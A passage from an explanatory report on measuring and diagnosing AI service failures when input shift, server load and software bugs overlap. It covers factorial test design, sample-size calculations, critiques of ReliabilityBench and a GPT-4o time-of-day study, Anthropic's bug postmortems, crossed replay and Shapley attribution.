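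*Detent* (2026), which presents a method for keeping answers independent of load, reports a test in which a standard server received 1,319 school mathematics problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and then all at once. The wording changed on 790 problems with one model and 484 with another, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Comparing the texts alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect of load on the answers.

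Using the same problems at each load also made the comparison more precise. If at most 33 answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most 0.44 percentage points. With different problems at each load and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error would be 0.85 percentage points.

### Repeat the cells near collapse

Performance can collapse over a fairly small range of load. Barazandeh and colleagues sent bursts of requests to the language model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor. When they raised the number of requests in a burst from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The server's throughput in tokens per second tripled over the same range, so a tester who measured only throughput would have seen an improvement.

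Near the point of collapse, one run may recover from a burst while another stays overloaded. Suppose half the runs succeed on 85% of requests and the other half on 10%. The average of four runs then has a standard error of about 19 points, no matter how many requests each run contains. The tester should therefore add runs near this point instead of lengthening them, and should report each run separately, because no run has a success rate close to the 47.5% average.

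Barazandeh and colleagues followed this principle. They scored 72 reasoned answers at each load but calculated their margin of error by treating the 12 separate sessions on the processor as the independent observations.

### ReliabilityBench

ReliabilityBench is the best-known attempt to test AI agents under both kinds of stress in one grid. Gupta defined a "reliability surface" with three dimensions: how many repeated attempts must all succeed, how strongly the task's wording is changed, and how often the agent's tools fail. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A typical task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. A program then checks whether Bob has a confirmed seat on that flight, so the wording of the agent's reply does not matter.

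The experiment used three levels of perturbation. The lightest left the task unchanged, the next used synonyms and different date formats, and the strongest added paraphrases, distracting details and mid-task corrections. Tool faults were either absent or affected about 17.5% of calls. The experiment compared two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Both designs attempted every task twice in each condition, which gave 480 episodes for each of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 episodes tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

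Gupta reports that Gemini's success rate was 96.9% on unchanged tasks, 88.1% under the strongest perturbation, and 84.0% under perturbation and faults together. GPT-4o did about as well at 82 times the cost. Both models were available in December 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The published numbers are not enough to determine whether the two stressors interact. Each combination of perturbation and faults had 80 episodes per model, but 96.9% is not a possible result from 80 episodes. It fits 155 out of 160, which suggests that it averages the conditions with and without faults. The 88.1% also fits a total of 160, as 141 out of 160. Yet the paper also presents 96.9% as the rate with neither stressor. The table below shows how much the results depend on which reading is correct.

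| | 96.9% and 88.1% exclude faults | 96.9% and 88.1% average over faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Perturbation only | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| Faults only | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| Both | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Additive interaction | +4.7 points | −7.5 points |

In the first reading, the faults-only rate comes from the reported drops of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion. In the second, it comes from the separate fault experiment, assuming that experiment used Gemini on unchanged tasks, with 84.0% rounded to the nearest possible count, 67 out of 80. Together, the stressors do less harm than expected on one reading and more on the other, but both estimates are within about 1.3 standard errors of zero.

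The ranking of fault types is no more reliable. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with mixed faults and 93.75% with rate limits, which Gupta identifies as the most damaging fault. With 80 episodes of each type, the best and worst results differ by only four successes. By Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two small groups, a gap at least this large would occur about 21% of the time even if timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful. Comparing only the best and worst of four types makes such a gap more likely.

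A more basic limit is that ReliabilityBench injects faults instead of applying real load. The test program returns an error message for a timeout or rate limit, whereas a real overload would also make the agent wait. The fault rate also stays the same however many calls the agents make. ReAct made an average of 1.2 extra tool calls after each fault and Reflexion made 1.8, which would add to the load on a busy server. Half of the mixed faults were incomplete data, outdated data or changed data formats rather than timeouts or rate limits. ReliabilityBench therefore measures how agents cope with some symptoms of overload, but it cannot reproduce a queue or a retry storm.

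### Newer tests of the combination

Newer studies still mostly vary one stressor at a time. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) ran a full factorial test with 1,350 cells but turned off distracting tools to isolate the effect of faults. *AgentPerturb* applied each family of perturbations separately and left combinations to future work. *ContinuityBench* judged answers under load but reported results only for 100 simultaneous conversations. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes a similar gap in work on small devices, where one earlier study stressed the hardware to test failure detection and another measured speed without degrading the images.

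Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026), in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, come closer to crossing the two stressors. They replayed driving video that included rain, snow, fog, darkness and dirty lenses while other work competed for the processor. A program chose among four versions of an object detector to finish each frame before its deadline. One version of this program treated a degraded image as a sign that the processor might be busy, and another treated the two as unrelated.

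When Roy and colleagues made the busy periods coincide with the degraded images, heeding the warning reduced missed deadlines by 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points, with the largest drop in fog, from 42.3% to 32.9%. When they spread the same amount of competing work evenly over time, heeding the warning made no difference to the number of missed deadlines. They then looked for a natural link between bad images and a busy processor in eight recordings. They ran 24 tests and found no link after correcting for multiple testing and repeating the one test that had looked promising.

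The experiment varied both stressors, but it compared two programs and did not report success rates for clear and degraded images at light and heavy load, so it gives no estimate of how the stressors interact. Its accuracy scores are also weak evidence because they measure agreement with the most compute-intensive detector. Agreement ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, but on 500 rainy frames all four detectors scored 0.19 to 0.22 against independent annotations.

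The failure to find a natural link also matters for factorial tests, which create every combination whether or not it is common. Suppose the airline's extra loss of 10 points is correct. If 5% of requests are both shifted and sent under heavy load, the interaction causes 5 extra failures per 1,000 requests overall. If only 0.5% are, it causes one extra failure per 2,000. To calculate the overall effect, the operator therefore has to combine the loss measured in the test with an estimate, from real traffic, of how often the two stressors occur together.

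### Calculate the sample size

A tester can estimate before the experiment how many requests it needs. With n independent requests in each cell, the earlier formula for the standard error of an additive interaction shortens to √(S/n), where S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four success rates. Since ReliabilityBench does not clearly report all four rates, suppose they are 0.97 with neither stressor, 0.88 with perturbation, 0.92 with faults and 0.84 with both. Then

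S = 0.0291 + 0.1056 + 0.0736 + 0.1344 = 0.3427

With 80 episodes per cell, the standard error is √(0.3427/80), or about 6.5 points, so a 95% interval would extend almost 13 points in each direction.

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true interaction must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 ensures that 80% of estimates fall beyond it. For an interaction of size d, the required number per cell is

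n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × S ÷ d²

For a 3-point interaction, this is 7.84 × 0.3427 ÷ 0.0009, or roughly 3,000 requests per cell and 12,000 in all.

| Interaction to detect | Requests per cell |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 3,000 |
| 1 point | 27,000 |

With 80 requests per cell, the test would have 80% power only for interactions of about 18 points or larger. The number of requests needed also depends on the assumed rates. The airline's rates are closer to 50%, where results vary more, so a test using them would need about 4,100 requests per cell to detect a 3-point interaction.

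The calculation assumes independent episodes, but ReliabilityBench's 80 episodes per cell came from 20 tasks, each attempted four times. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5. The 80 episodes then carry as much information as 32 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 6.5 to 10.3 points. Using the same tasks in every cell offsets some of this increase, because a task that is always hard lowers all four rates equally, so its effect cancels out of the interaction.

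*ContinuityBench* has the same issue: it pools five runs of the same 150 conversations into 750 observations and describes the resulting interval as reflecting the total sample size. But repeating a conversation reveals less about new conversations than testing a different one. A tester with a fixed budget usually learns more from new questions than from repeating old ones, except near collapse, where extra runs are worthwhile.

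### Cheaper designs for many stressors

Each added on/off stressor doubles the number of combinations, so five stressors make 32 and ten make 1,024. A fractional factorial test runs only a chosen subset, but some effects then become impossible to tell apart.

Suppose the airline adds slow search as a third stressor and runs four of the eight combinations. In this example slow search has no effect, so the success rates are the same as in the airline's earlier table.

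| Shift | Heavy load | Slow search | Timely-correct rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Yes | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.85 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

The average rate is 0.825 with slow search and 0.875 without it, so slow search appears to lower the rate by 5 percentage points. But the whole difference comes from the interaction between shift and load. Because slow search is on exactly when shift and load are both present or both absent, these four runs cannot separate its effect from that interaction, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

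Running a larger fraction of the combinations can avoid the problem. With five stressors, the tester could run the 16 combinations in which an even number are on, then estimate the interaction of every pair, provided the interaction among the other three stressors is negligible. This takes no more requests in total. Each on-off combination of a given pair appears in four of the 16 runs, so 750 requests per run provide the 3,000 calculated above, assuming similar success rates. But each estimate is an average over the other stressors, so it could miss an interaction that appears only when search is slow. Testing all ten pairs also increases the risk of a false alarm. If none of them interact, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of at least one.

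Pairwise testing needs even fewer runs, because it requires only that every combination of levels for every pair of stressors appears in at least one run. For shift, heavy load, slow search and a quantised model, five runs are enough. One run applies no stressors, and each of the other four omits a different stressor and applies the rest. Six runs can cover every pair among ten stressors.

This is a good way to find crashes and other failures that happen every time a certain pair occurs, but a poor way to measure reliability. None of the five runs applies a stressor alone, so they cannot show whether a joint loss exceeds the separate ones. Every run that combines shift and heavy load also includes slow search or a quantised model, and no run applies all four stressors. With ten stressors, any three have eight on-off combinations, so six runs must miss at least two of these.

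Testers can also adapt an experiment while it runs. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) discusses this for online experiments, in which users arrive one after another. Sending more requests to the worst combinations would find severe failures sooner but leave fewer for the single-stressor cells needed to estimate the interaction. With many stressors and a small budget, the airline could use pairwise runs to find outright breakdowns, then a fractional test to identify suspicious pairs. It could keep most of its requests for a full four-cell test of the pair that matters most.

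## Recognising and separating overlapping failures in a running system

Unlike a tester, who decides when to apply each stressor, the operator of a running system has to work out afterwards what went wrong. Suppose the airline's timely-correct rate falls from 95% to 70% in an hour when passengers ask new questions, the queue grows and an engineer installs a software update. Any of the three could have caused the fall, and part of it could be chance. To tell them apart, the airline needs a record of what happened to each request.

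### What to record with each request

Each field in the table separates explanations that otherwise look alike.

| Field | What it helps to tell apart |
| --- | --- |
| Input features, such as topic, length and language | Harder questions and a worse service |
| Queue time | Waiting and slow computation |
| Batch size | A bug that depends on load and one that does not |
| Server and hardware | A fault on some machines and a problem everywhere |
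| Model version and full system prompt | A change by the operator and a change in traffic |
| Reduced mode | A deliberate saving and an accidental error |
| Retries, linked to the first attempt | More users and the same users asking again |
| Outcome: on time, late or dropped; right or wrong | Lateness and error |

The program that receives requests should create each request's record on arrival, before any server can drop the request. Requests join and leave a batch while the model generates an answer, so a single number can't fully describe the batch size. Recording the smallest and largest sizes during the answer is a reasonable minimum.

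*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that changing only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service adds to each request, could change a model's scores. With one date, the model gpt-oss scored 12.5 percentage points lower on a test of following instructions, partly because more of its answers never finished. The researchers had searched 1,096 dates for the ones that changed the output most, and this result was borderline significant, so ordinary dates probably matter much less. Still, an effect that changes with the date could be mistaken for an effect of load.

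Operators need to record the model version for every call, because one request can involve several models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code found that it handed some subtasks to a smaller model, and that only its detailed logs showed this.

Correctness takes the most work to record because someone has to grade the answers. Grading a sample is enough, but a purely random sample may contain too few requests that are both unfamiliar and heavily delayed. If these make up 1% of requests, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them. The airline could instead grade 500 requests from each of the four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar and prompt or delayed, then weight the results by each combination's share of traffic.

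### How dropped and repeated requests distort the record

If the operator analyses only answered requests, load can hide a shift. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 passengers ask about the new refund rule, up from 40 before the storm. The overloaded server rejects long requests more often, and questions about the rule are longer, so it answers 80% of the familiar questions (680) but only 20% of those about the rule (30). A drift monitor, which compares recent inputs with earlier ones, then finds the rule in 4.2% of answered requests, close to the usual 4%, and raises no alarm.

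The size of this distortion depends on how the two answer rates compare:

odds among answered requests = odds among arrivals × (rule questions' answer rate ÷ familiar questions' answer rate)

In the example, the odds are 150/850 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.044, which is a share of 4.2%. Selective dropping can also cause a false alarm. If questions about the rule had made up 15% of the total for months and the server began dropping requests at these rates, the monitor would show a fall from 15% to 4.2% even though passengers' questions had not changed.

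Selective dropping also inflates accuracy estimates. If the model is again right on 94% of familiar questions and 60% of those about the rule, its accuracy is 92.6% on the answered requests but would be 88.9% on all arrivals. Statisticians correct for this with inverse probability weighting, which weights each answered request by one divided by its group's answer rate. Each answered question about the rule counts as 5 and each familiar one as 1.25, so the weighted totals match the original 150 questions about the rule and 850 familiar ones.

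The correction works only if the log contains the features of dropped requests, and it assumes that the dropped requests in a group resemble the answered ones. If the server drops every request in a group, there are no answers to weight. The 88.9% figure is an estimate of how well the model would have done had the server answered every request, but the service still failed all 290 passengers whose requests it dropped.

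Retries distort the record in the other direction. Suppose 5% of passengers ask about the rule, always get a wrong answer and make five attempts each on average. If nobody else retries, they send 21% of logged requests. A monitor that counts attempts would overstate the shift fourfold, so each retry needs a link to the first attempt.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is one of the most detailed published accounts of overlapping failures in a running AI service. It describes three bugs that made some of the answers from its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

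| Bug | Began | First fix or rollback | Models | Typical symptom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Wrong settings for token generation | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Faulty selection of likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

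The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing (how a service spreads requests across its servers) accidentally sent more short requests to the long-prompt servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The routing change could spread an existing fault at any level of load, so the rise from 0.8% to 16% doesn't show that the system was overloaded. Anthropic published no traffic figures, and unusually high demand is not the obvious explanation because 31 August was the Sunday of a US holiday weekend.

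About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active in this period had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so after one request reached a wrong server, the user's follow-up requests usually went there too. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and Anthropic received contradictory reports. Because of sticky routing, an analyst should count affected users or conversations instead of single answers.

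Engineers had already worked around one form of the token-selection bug in December 2024. Before a model picks its next token, a program narrows the choice to the most probable candidates, an operation called top-k. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so several chips have to produce a consistent ranking. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so the chips could rank different tokens as most probable. The most probable token then sometimes disappeared from the candidates.

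In late August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround and deployed a rewrite that they believed fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding another bug in a faster, approximate version of top-k, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failures also depended on which operations ran before or after top-k, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually replaced the approximate version with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

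Because busy servers tend to form larger batches, a bug like this can make answer quality depend on load. However, the failures do not necessarily increase steadily with load, because only certain batch sizes triggered them. Anthropic did not report how the failure rate varied with load.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the problem. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged token did not always spoil the final answer. The company ran evaluations regularly, but not continuously on its production systems. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made failures harder to reproduce.

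Averaging over all servers makes a fault like the routing bug hard to find. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones. The table shows roughly how many graded answers an operator needs in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Answers per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
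| Before and after, 0.8% of requests affected | 0.16 points | 550,000 |
| Before and after, 16% affected | 3.2 points | 1,600 |
| Wrong servers and correct servers | 20 points | 60 |

These accuracies are invented, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were. But the calculation shows why recording which server handled each request is more useful than running a much larger test.

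Separating the bugs took weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed two bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the models affected by the token-selection bug on 12 September. A third bug, which corrupted token generation, appeared only in the postmortem of 17 September, although engineers had fixed it with a rollback on 2 September.

The faults were easier to separate partly because they affected different models and platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the corrupted output did not occur on either. Foreign characters in the output suggested a fault in token generation. Engineers reproduced the top-k bug with a small program that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. Users' reports of problems with Opus 3 also fitted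 that bug.

Sonnet 4 remained the difficult case because all three bugs may have affected it in the last week of August. The public log first listed it among the models affected by the token-selection bug, but the postmortem lists it only as possibly affected. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change as a precaution.

### Deliberate and accidental reductions

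Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this in the postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The bugs it described are consistent with that statement, though outsiders cannot verify the claim. The denial also concerns only what the company chooses to do, so an accidental effect of load, such as a bug at certain batch sizes, would not contradict it.

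An operator can use its logs to tell whether a drop in answer quality was deliberate. A deliberate reduction changes the reduced-mode field or the configuration, often when load crosses a set threshold, whereas an accidental drop leaves both unchanged. In either case, people outside the company see only worse answers at busy times.

A second case at Anthropic shows that the two can mix. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces more than a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

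On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less delay. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them resume faster. A bug then cleared reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug also added load, because the altered requests no longer matched the server's stored results and the server had to process their text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

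On 16 April, after weeks of internal tests had found no harm, the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop, and the engineers removed the instruction on 20 April.

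Anthropic deliberately traded quality for speed when it lowered the default effort. The reasoning was lost by accident in a change meant to improve speed, and the word limit was deliberate but had an effect the company did not expect. In the same post, Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Someone who noticed the lower default effort might reasonably disagree, although users could raise the setting again.

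The dates of the changes make it possible to separate their effects on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Word limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Each change was in effect alone on some days, and on six days none was. Users who had chosen their own effort setting and sessions that never sat idle for an hour allow further comparisons. Anthropic did not publish quality scores for these periods, so outsiders cannot make the comparisons with its data. Comparing dates also cannot isolate the effect of the word limits on Opus 4.7, because the model launched on the day they took effect. For that model, removing the instruction in a test was the right method.

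Internal use had not exposed the problems either. Many staff used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

It is less clear whether a shortage of computing power influenced these decisions. The Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". InfoQ reports that one commenter suspected idle sessions were cleared because of cost rather than delay. But Anthropic says that customers who called the models directly through its API saw no decline. If overloaded servers had been making the answers worse, those customers should have noticed it too, unless they had separate capacity.

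InfoQ describes an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and reason less beforehand. This change fits both the lower effort setting and the lost reasoning, so the symptoms alone would not have distinguished them.

An investigation may also find no dominant cause. When users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex complained of a decline, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found no conclusive large fault. The team instead blamed several smaller problems and changes in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged.

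### Does GPT-4o get worse at busy times?

Researchers without access to a provider's logs sometimes use the time of day as a substitute for load, since demand varies over the day. In data on hosted open-weight models from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), requests were fewest between about 6 and 8 in the morning and peaked between 3 and 4 in the afternoon.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for a similar rhythm in answer quality. From August to October 2025, they sent the same physics question to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, for a total of 6,930 times. The question had four options, and each one correctly selected or rejected earned a quarter of a point. They averaged the ten scores at each time and searched for cycles using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into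 regular waves.

One study found that six significant cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages. It suggests that providers may use methods that need less compute when servers are busy, but it did not measure server load and acknowledges that it does not establish a cause.

The study's own figures suggest that chance could explain nearly all the variation. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260. If quality never changed, averages of ten independent answers would still vary, with a variance of

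0.260² ÷ 10 = 0.0068

The total variance of the averages follows from the reported cycles. Their powers, which measure how much variance each contributes, add up to 0.00139. Since this is 20.3% of the total, the total is

0.00139 ÷ 0.203 = 0.0069

Sampling noise would therefore account for almost 99% of the variance, which leaves very little for a daily or weekly rhythm.

This is a rough calculation from rounded figures. The standard deviation of 0.260 includes any real changes over time, and Tschisgale and Wulff replaced nine missing averages with the overall mean, which slightly lowers the total variance. Correcting for both raises the estimated real share from about 1% to 3%. A variance estimated from about 700 points has a standard error of about 5%, so a real share of 10% remains possible. But a real share of 20.3% would have produced a total variance of about 0.0083, a fifth more than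 the published figures imply.

Finding six cycles is also unremarkable. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so noise alone would produce about four false cycles. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would appear about 28% of the time. They are not quite independent, because the method spreads each wave over neighbouring frequencies, so false results are more likely to cluster. Two of the six cycles, at 5.5 and 7.3 days, are neighbours.

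Six cycles that passed the study's threshold would seem important even in pure noise. By the standard formulas, a cycle would need to account for about 3% of the total variance to pass, so any six that passed would together account for at least about 18%, close to the reported 20.3%.

The measured periods give mixed support for a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Such a rhythm should produce cycles of 21 and 28 hours. The study found cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and none at 24. It links a 9.6-hour cycle to expected ones at about 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but its formula gives 11.2 and 12.9. Including higher multiples of the weekly frequency could bring the prediction closer, but with enough of them almost any cycle would match.

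None of this proves that GPT-4o's quality was constant. Tschisgale and Wulff published their data, so other researchers could look for cycles in the first half of the series, then test only those cycles in the second half. A new study should also record response times, which would give at least an indirect measure of load.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication, but used other models. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, they analysed 50,173 timed answers from seven systems between March and May 2026. After they allowed for differences between questions, the hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variation in correctness, and the day of the week at most 0.04%.

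Those percentages are for single answers. The GPT-4o study averaged ten answers, which removes most of the random variation, so the rhythm it reported would be about 2% for single answers. This comparison is rough because the two studies calculate their shares differently. Wang and colleagues also collected most sets of questions within a few days, and models answered many of them correctly nearly every time, which leaves little room for a cycle. Their result is evidence against a large daily effect in those systems, but it does not directly test the claim about GPT-4o.

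In the study by Wang and colleagues, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat products. Anyone monitoring a service from outside should therefore send questions by the same route as its users, as the Claude Code case also suggests.

Frequent testing helps only if the test is large enough. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 100 everyday tasks once a day. It found a slight decline in GPT-5.6 Sol between 26 and 27 July 2026, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. The timing suggests a link, but with so few tasks, each changed answer moves the score by about one percentage point. One run a day also can't show whether quality changes between quiet and busy hours.

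### Telling shift, load, faults and noise apart

Each of the four explanations predicts something different about which requests fail and what happens when an engineer repeats them.

| Cause | Sign in the log | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | Failures follow the type of input, on every server and at light load too | Rerun failed requests several times on an idle server. Most fail again |
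| Heavy load | For the same type of input, failures rise with queue time and fall when the queue clears | Send fixed questions at light and heavy load |
| Software fault | Failures start with an update, or cluster on one server, version or batch size | Run the same questions on affected and unaffected servers, then undo the update |
| Noise | The difference does not recur in new data | Repeat an unchanged test to see how much its scores vary |

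The check that takes the fewest resources to run continuously is a set of fixed questions with known answers. Because the questions never change, a fall in the score points to load, a fault or noise. If the score holds steady while users' success rate falls, distribution shift becomes a more likely cause. The answer key has to be kept current, because if an airline changes its refund rule but doesn't update the key, correct answers will look like failures.

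Engineers should compare servers on similar requests. Suppose every server fails on 5% of familiar questions and 15% of unfamiliar ones. If half of one server's questions are unfamiliar but only a tenth of the other servers' are, it fails 10% of the time and they fail 6% of the time. An engineer who sees only these overall rates might replace the first server, even though it works as well as the others. Sending the same fixed set of questions to every server avoids this mistake.

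If a request fails again when rerun on an idle server, the cause may be an unfamiliar input or a fault in the server, so the engineer needs a second check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a trusted copy of the model. Given the original prompt and answer, the copy calculates which token it would have generated at each step, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). In sound configurations, more than 98% of tokens matched, and differences in hardware and batching caused most of the mismatches.

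When Karvonen and colleagues reduced the served model's weights to 4 bits, their method identified the change almost perfectly from about 300 tokens. It also detected simulated bugs that affected 1% of tokens, but normal differences between processors hid the subtlest changes in the largest model they tested.

For the airline, this check would distinguish a software fault from distribution shift. If the model has never seen the new refund rule, the served and trusted copies give the same wrong answer, so their tokens match. If the tokens differ by more than usual, something has changed in the model or in the way the server runs it. The check cannot show whether anyone intended the change. It would also miss a search that timed out, because the trusted copy would receive the same incomplete prompt.

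A fault that depends on load, such as the top-k bug, can go undetected by every check on an idle server. One clue is a failure rate that jumps at particular batch sizes instead of rising steadily with queue time. The engineer can then rerun a failed request on a test server, adding other requests to match the batch size in the log. If the request still fails with no queue, waiting was not the cause.

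If the airline installs a new model and a new load balancer on the same day, engineers cannot tell from the timing of a failure which one caused it. Installing them on different days helps, as does leaving a randomly chosen tenth of traffic on the old version. Changes in load and in the mix of questions affect both versions at the same time, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the update.

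Shift and load are hardest to separate when a request fails only under both. The airline's unfamiliar questions might succeed on an idle server and its fixed questions might succeed under heavy load, so neither check would reproduce the failure. The engineer would have to run the recorded questions under a different load from the one they arrived with, a method called crossed replay.

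## Dividing a measured drop among its causes

The airline's log contains only two of the four rates in the table, 0.95 for an ordinary hour and 0.70 for the storm. The missing two are the rate for the storm's questions on idle servers and the rate for ordinary questions in the storm's queue. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the 25-point drop came from the questions and how much from the load.

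### Filling the two missing cells

Crossed replay measures both missing rates. Engineers set up a test copy of the service with the model version and settings used during the storm. They send it the storm's questions slowly enough to keep the servers as busy as in an ordinary hour. Then they send an ordinary hour's questions fast enough to match the storm's load, and grade both sets of answers. Suppose the results are 0.85 and 0.90, as in the airline's earlier test.

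As a check, the engineers should also replay each hour under its own load. If the system scores 0.78 on the storm's questions at the storm's load, instead of the logged 0.70, the replay is missing something that lowered the logged score by 8 points. They should then compare the four replayed rates with one another and report the 8 points as unexplained. If they combined the logged 0.70 with the replayed 0.85 and 0.90, they would mistake those 8 points for interaction.

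Retries are one likely cause of such a gap. The storm's log includes repeat requests from passengers whose first answers were late. Many of them would have had no reason to ask again if the servers had been idle, so replaying the whole log on idle servers sends too many requests. Replaying the ordinary hour's log under heavy load sends too few, because its passengers never faced a queue. Engineers can replay only first attempts and generate retries by a rule, but the result then depends on the rule.

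Live tools cause a different problem because their results change over time. A search for seats on yesterday's 14:05 flight no longer returns what it did, so the engineers have to play back recorded results. But some recorded searches timed out because of the load, and playing those failures back on idle servers would include some of the effect of heavy load in the light-load run. The engineers need to rerun those searches on a saved copy of the database.

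The cache's contents depend on what the servers did before the storm. Huang and Liu's agent servers were much slower without stored results, so a replay that starts with an empty cache could produce more late answers than the storm did. Replaying the preceding hour as a warm-up reduces this error.

Replay errors can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that choose the picture quality of streamed video. A simulator that replayed recorded network speeds predicted that a retuned program would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, but in real use it stalled 0.7 times as often. The simulator used the same recorded speeds whichever program it tested, but a program that requests smaller pieces of video can get a slower connection. *CausalSim* corrected for this with data from a trial that assigned programs to viewers at random.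 Its errors in predicting stall rates were at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the replay simulator.

During the next storm, the airline could also randomly assign 2% of conversations to reserve servers that it keeps lightly loaded. This would measure the rate for unfamiliar questions at light load with real passengers, live searches and natural retries. The other missing rate would still need a replay, because measuring it live would mean overloading the service on a quiet day.

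### Sharing 25 points between two causes

With all four rates, the airline can split the drop from 0.95 to 0.70 into two steps, but the size of each step depends on which stressor it counts first.

| Order | Loss assigned to shift | Loss assigned to load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift, then load | 10 points (0.95 to 0.85) | 15 points (0.85 to 0.70) |
| Load, then shift | 20 points (0.90 to 0.70) | 5 points (0.95 to 0.90) |
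| Average | 15 points | 10 points |

These averages are called Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide what a group of players wins together. Each player gets the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

For two stressors, this is the same as giving each the loss it causes alone plus half of the 10-point interaction, so shift gets 10 + 5 = 15 points and load gets 5 + 5 = 10. The equal split is a convention that treats the two stressors alike, and the measurements don't show that each caused half of the interaction.

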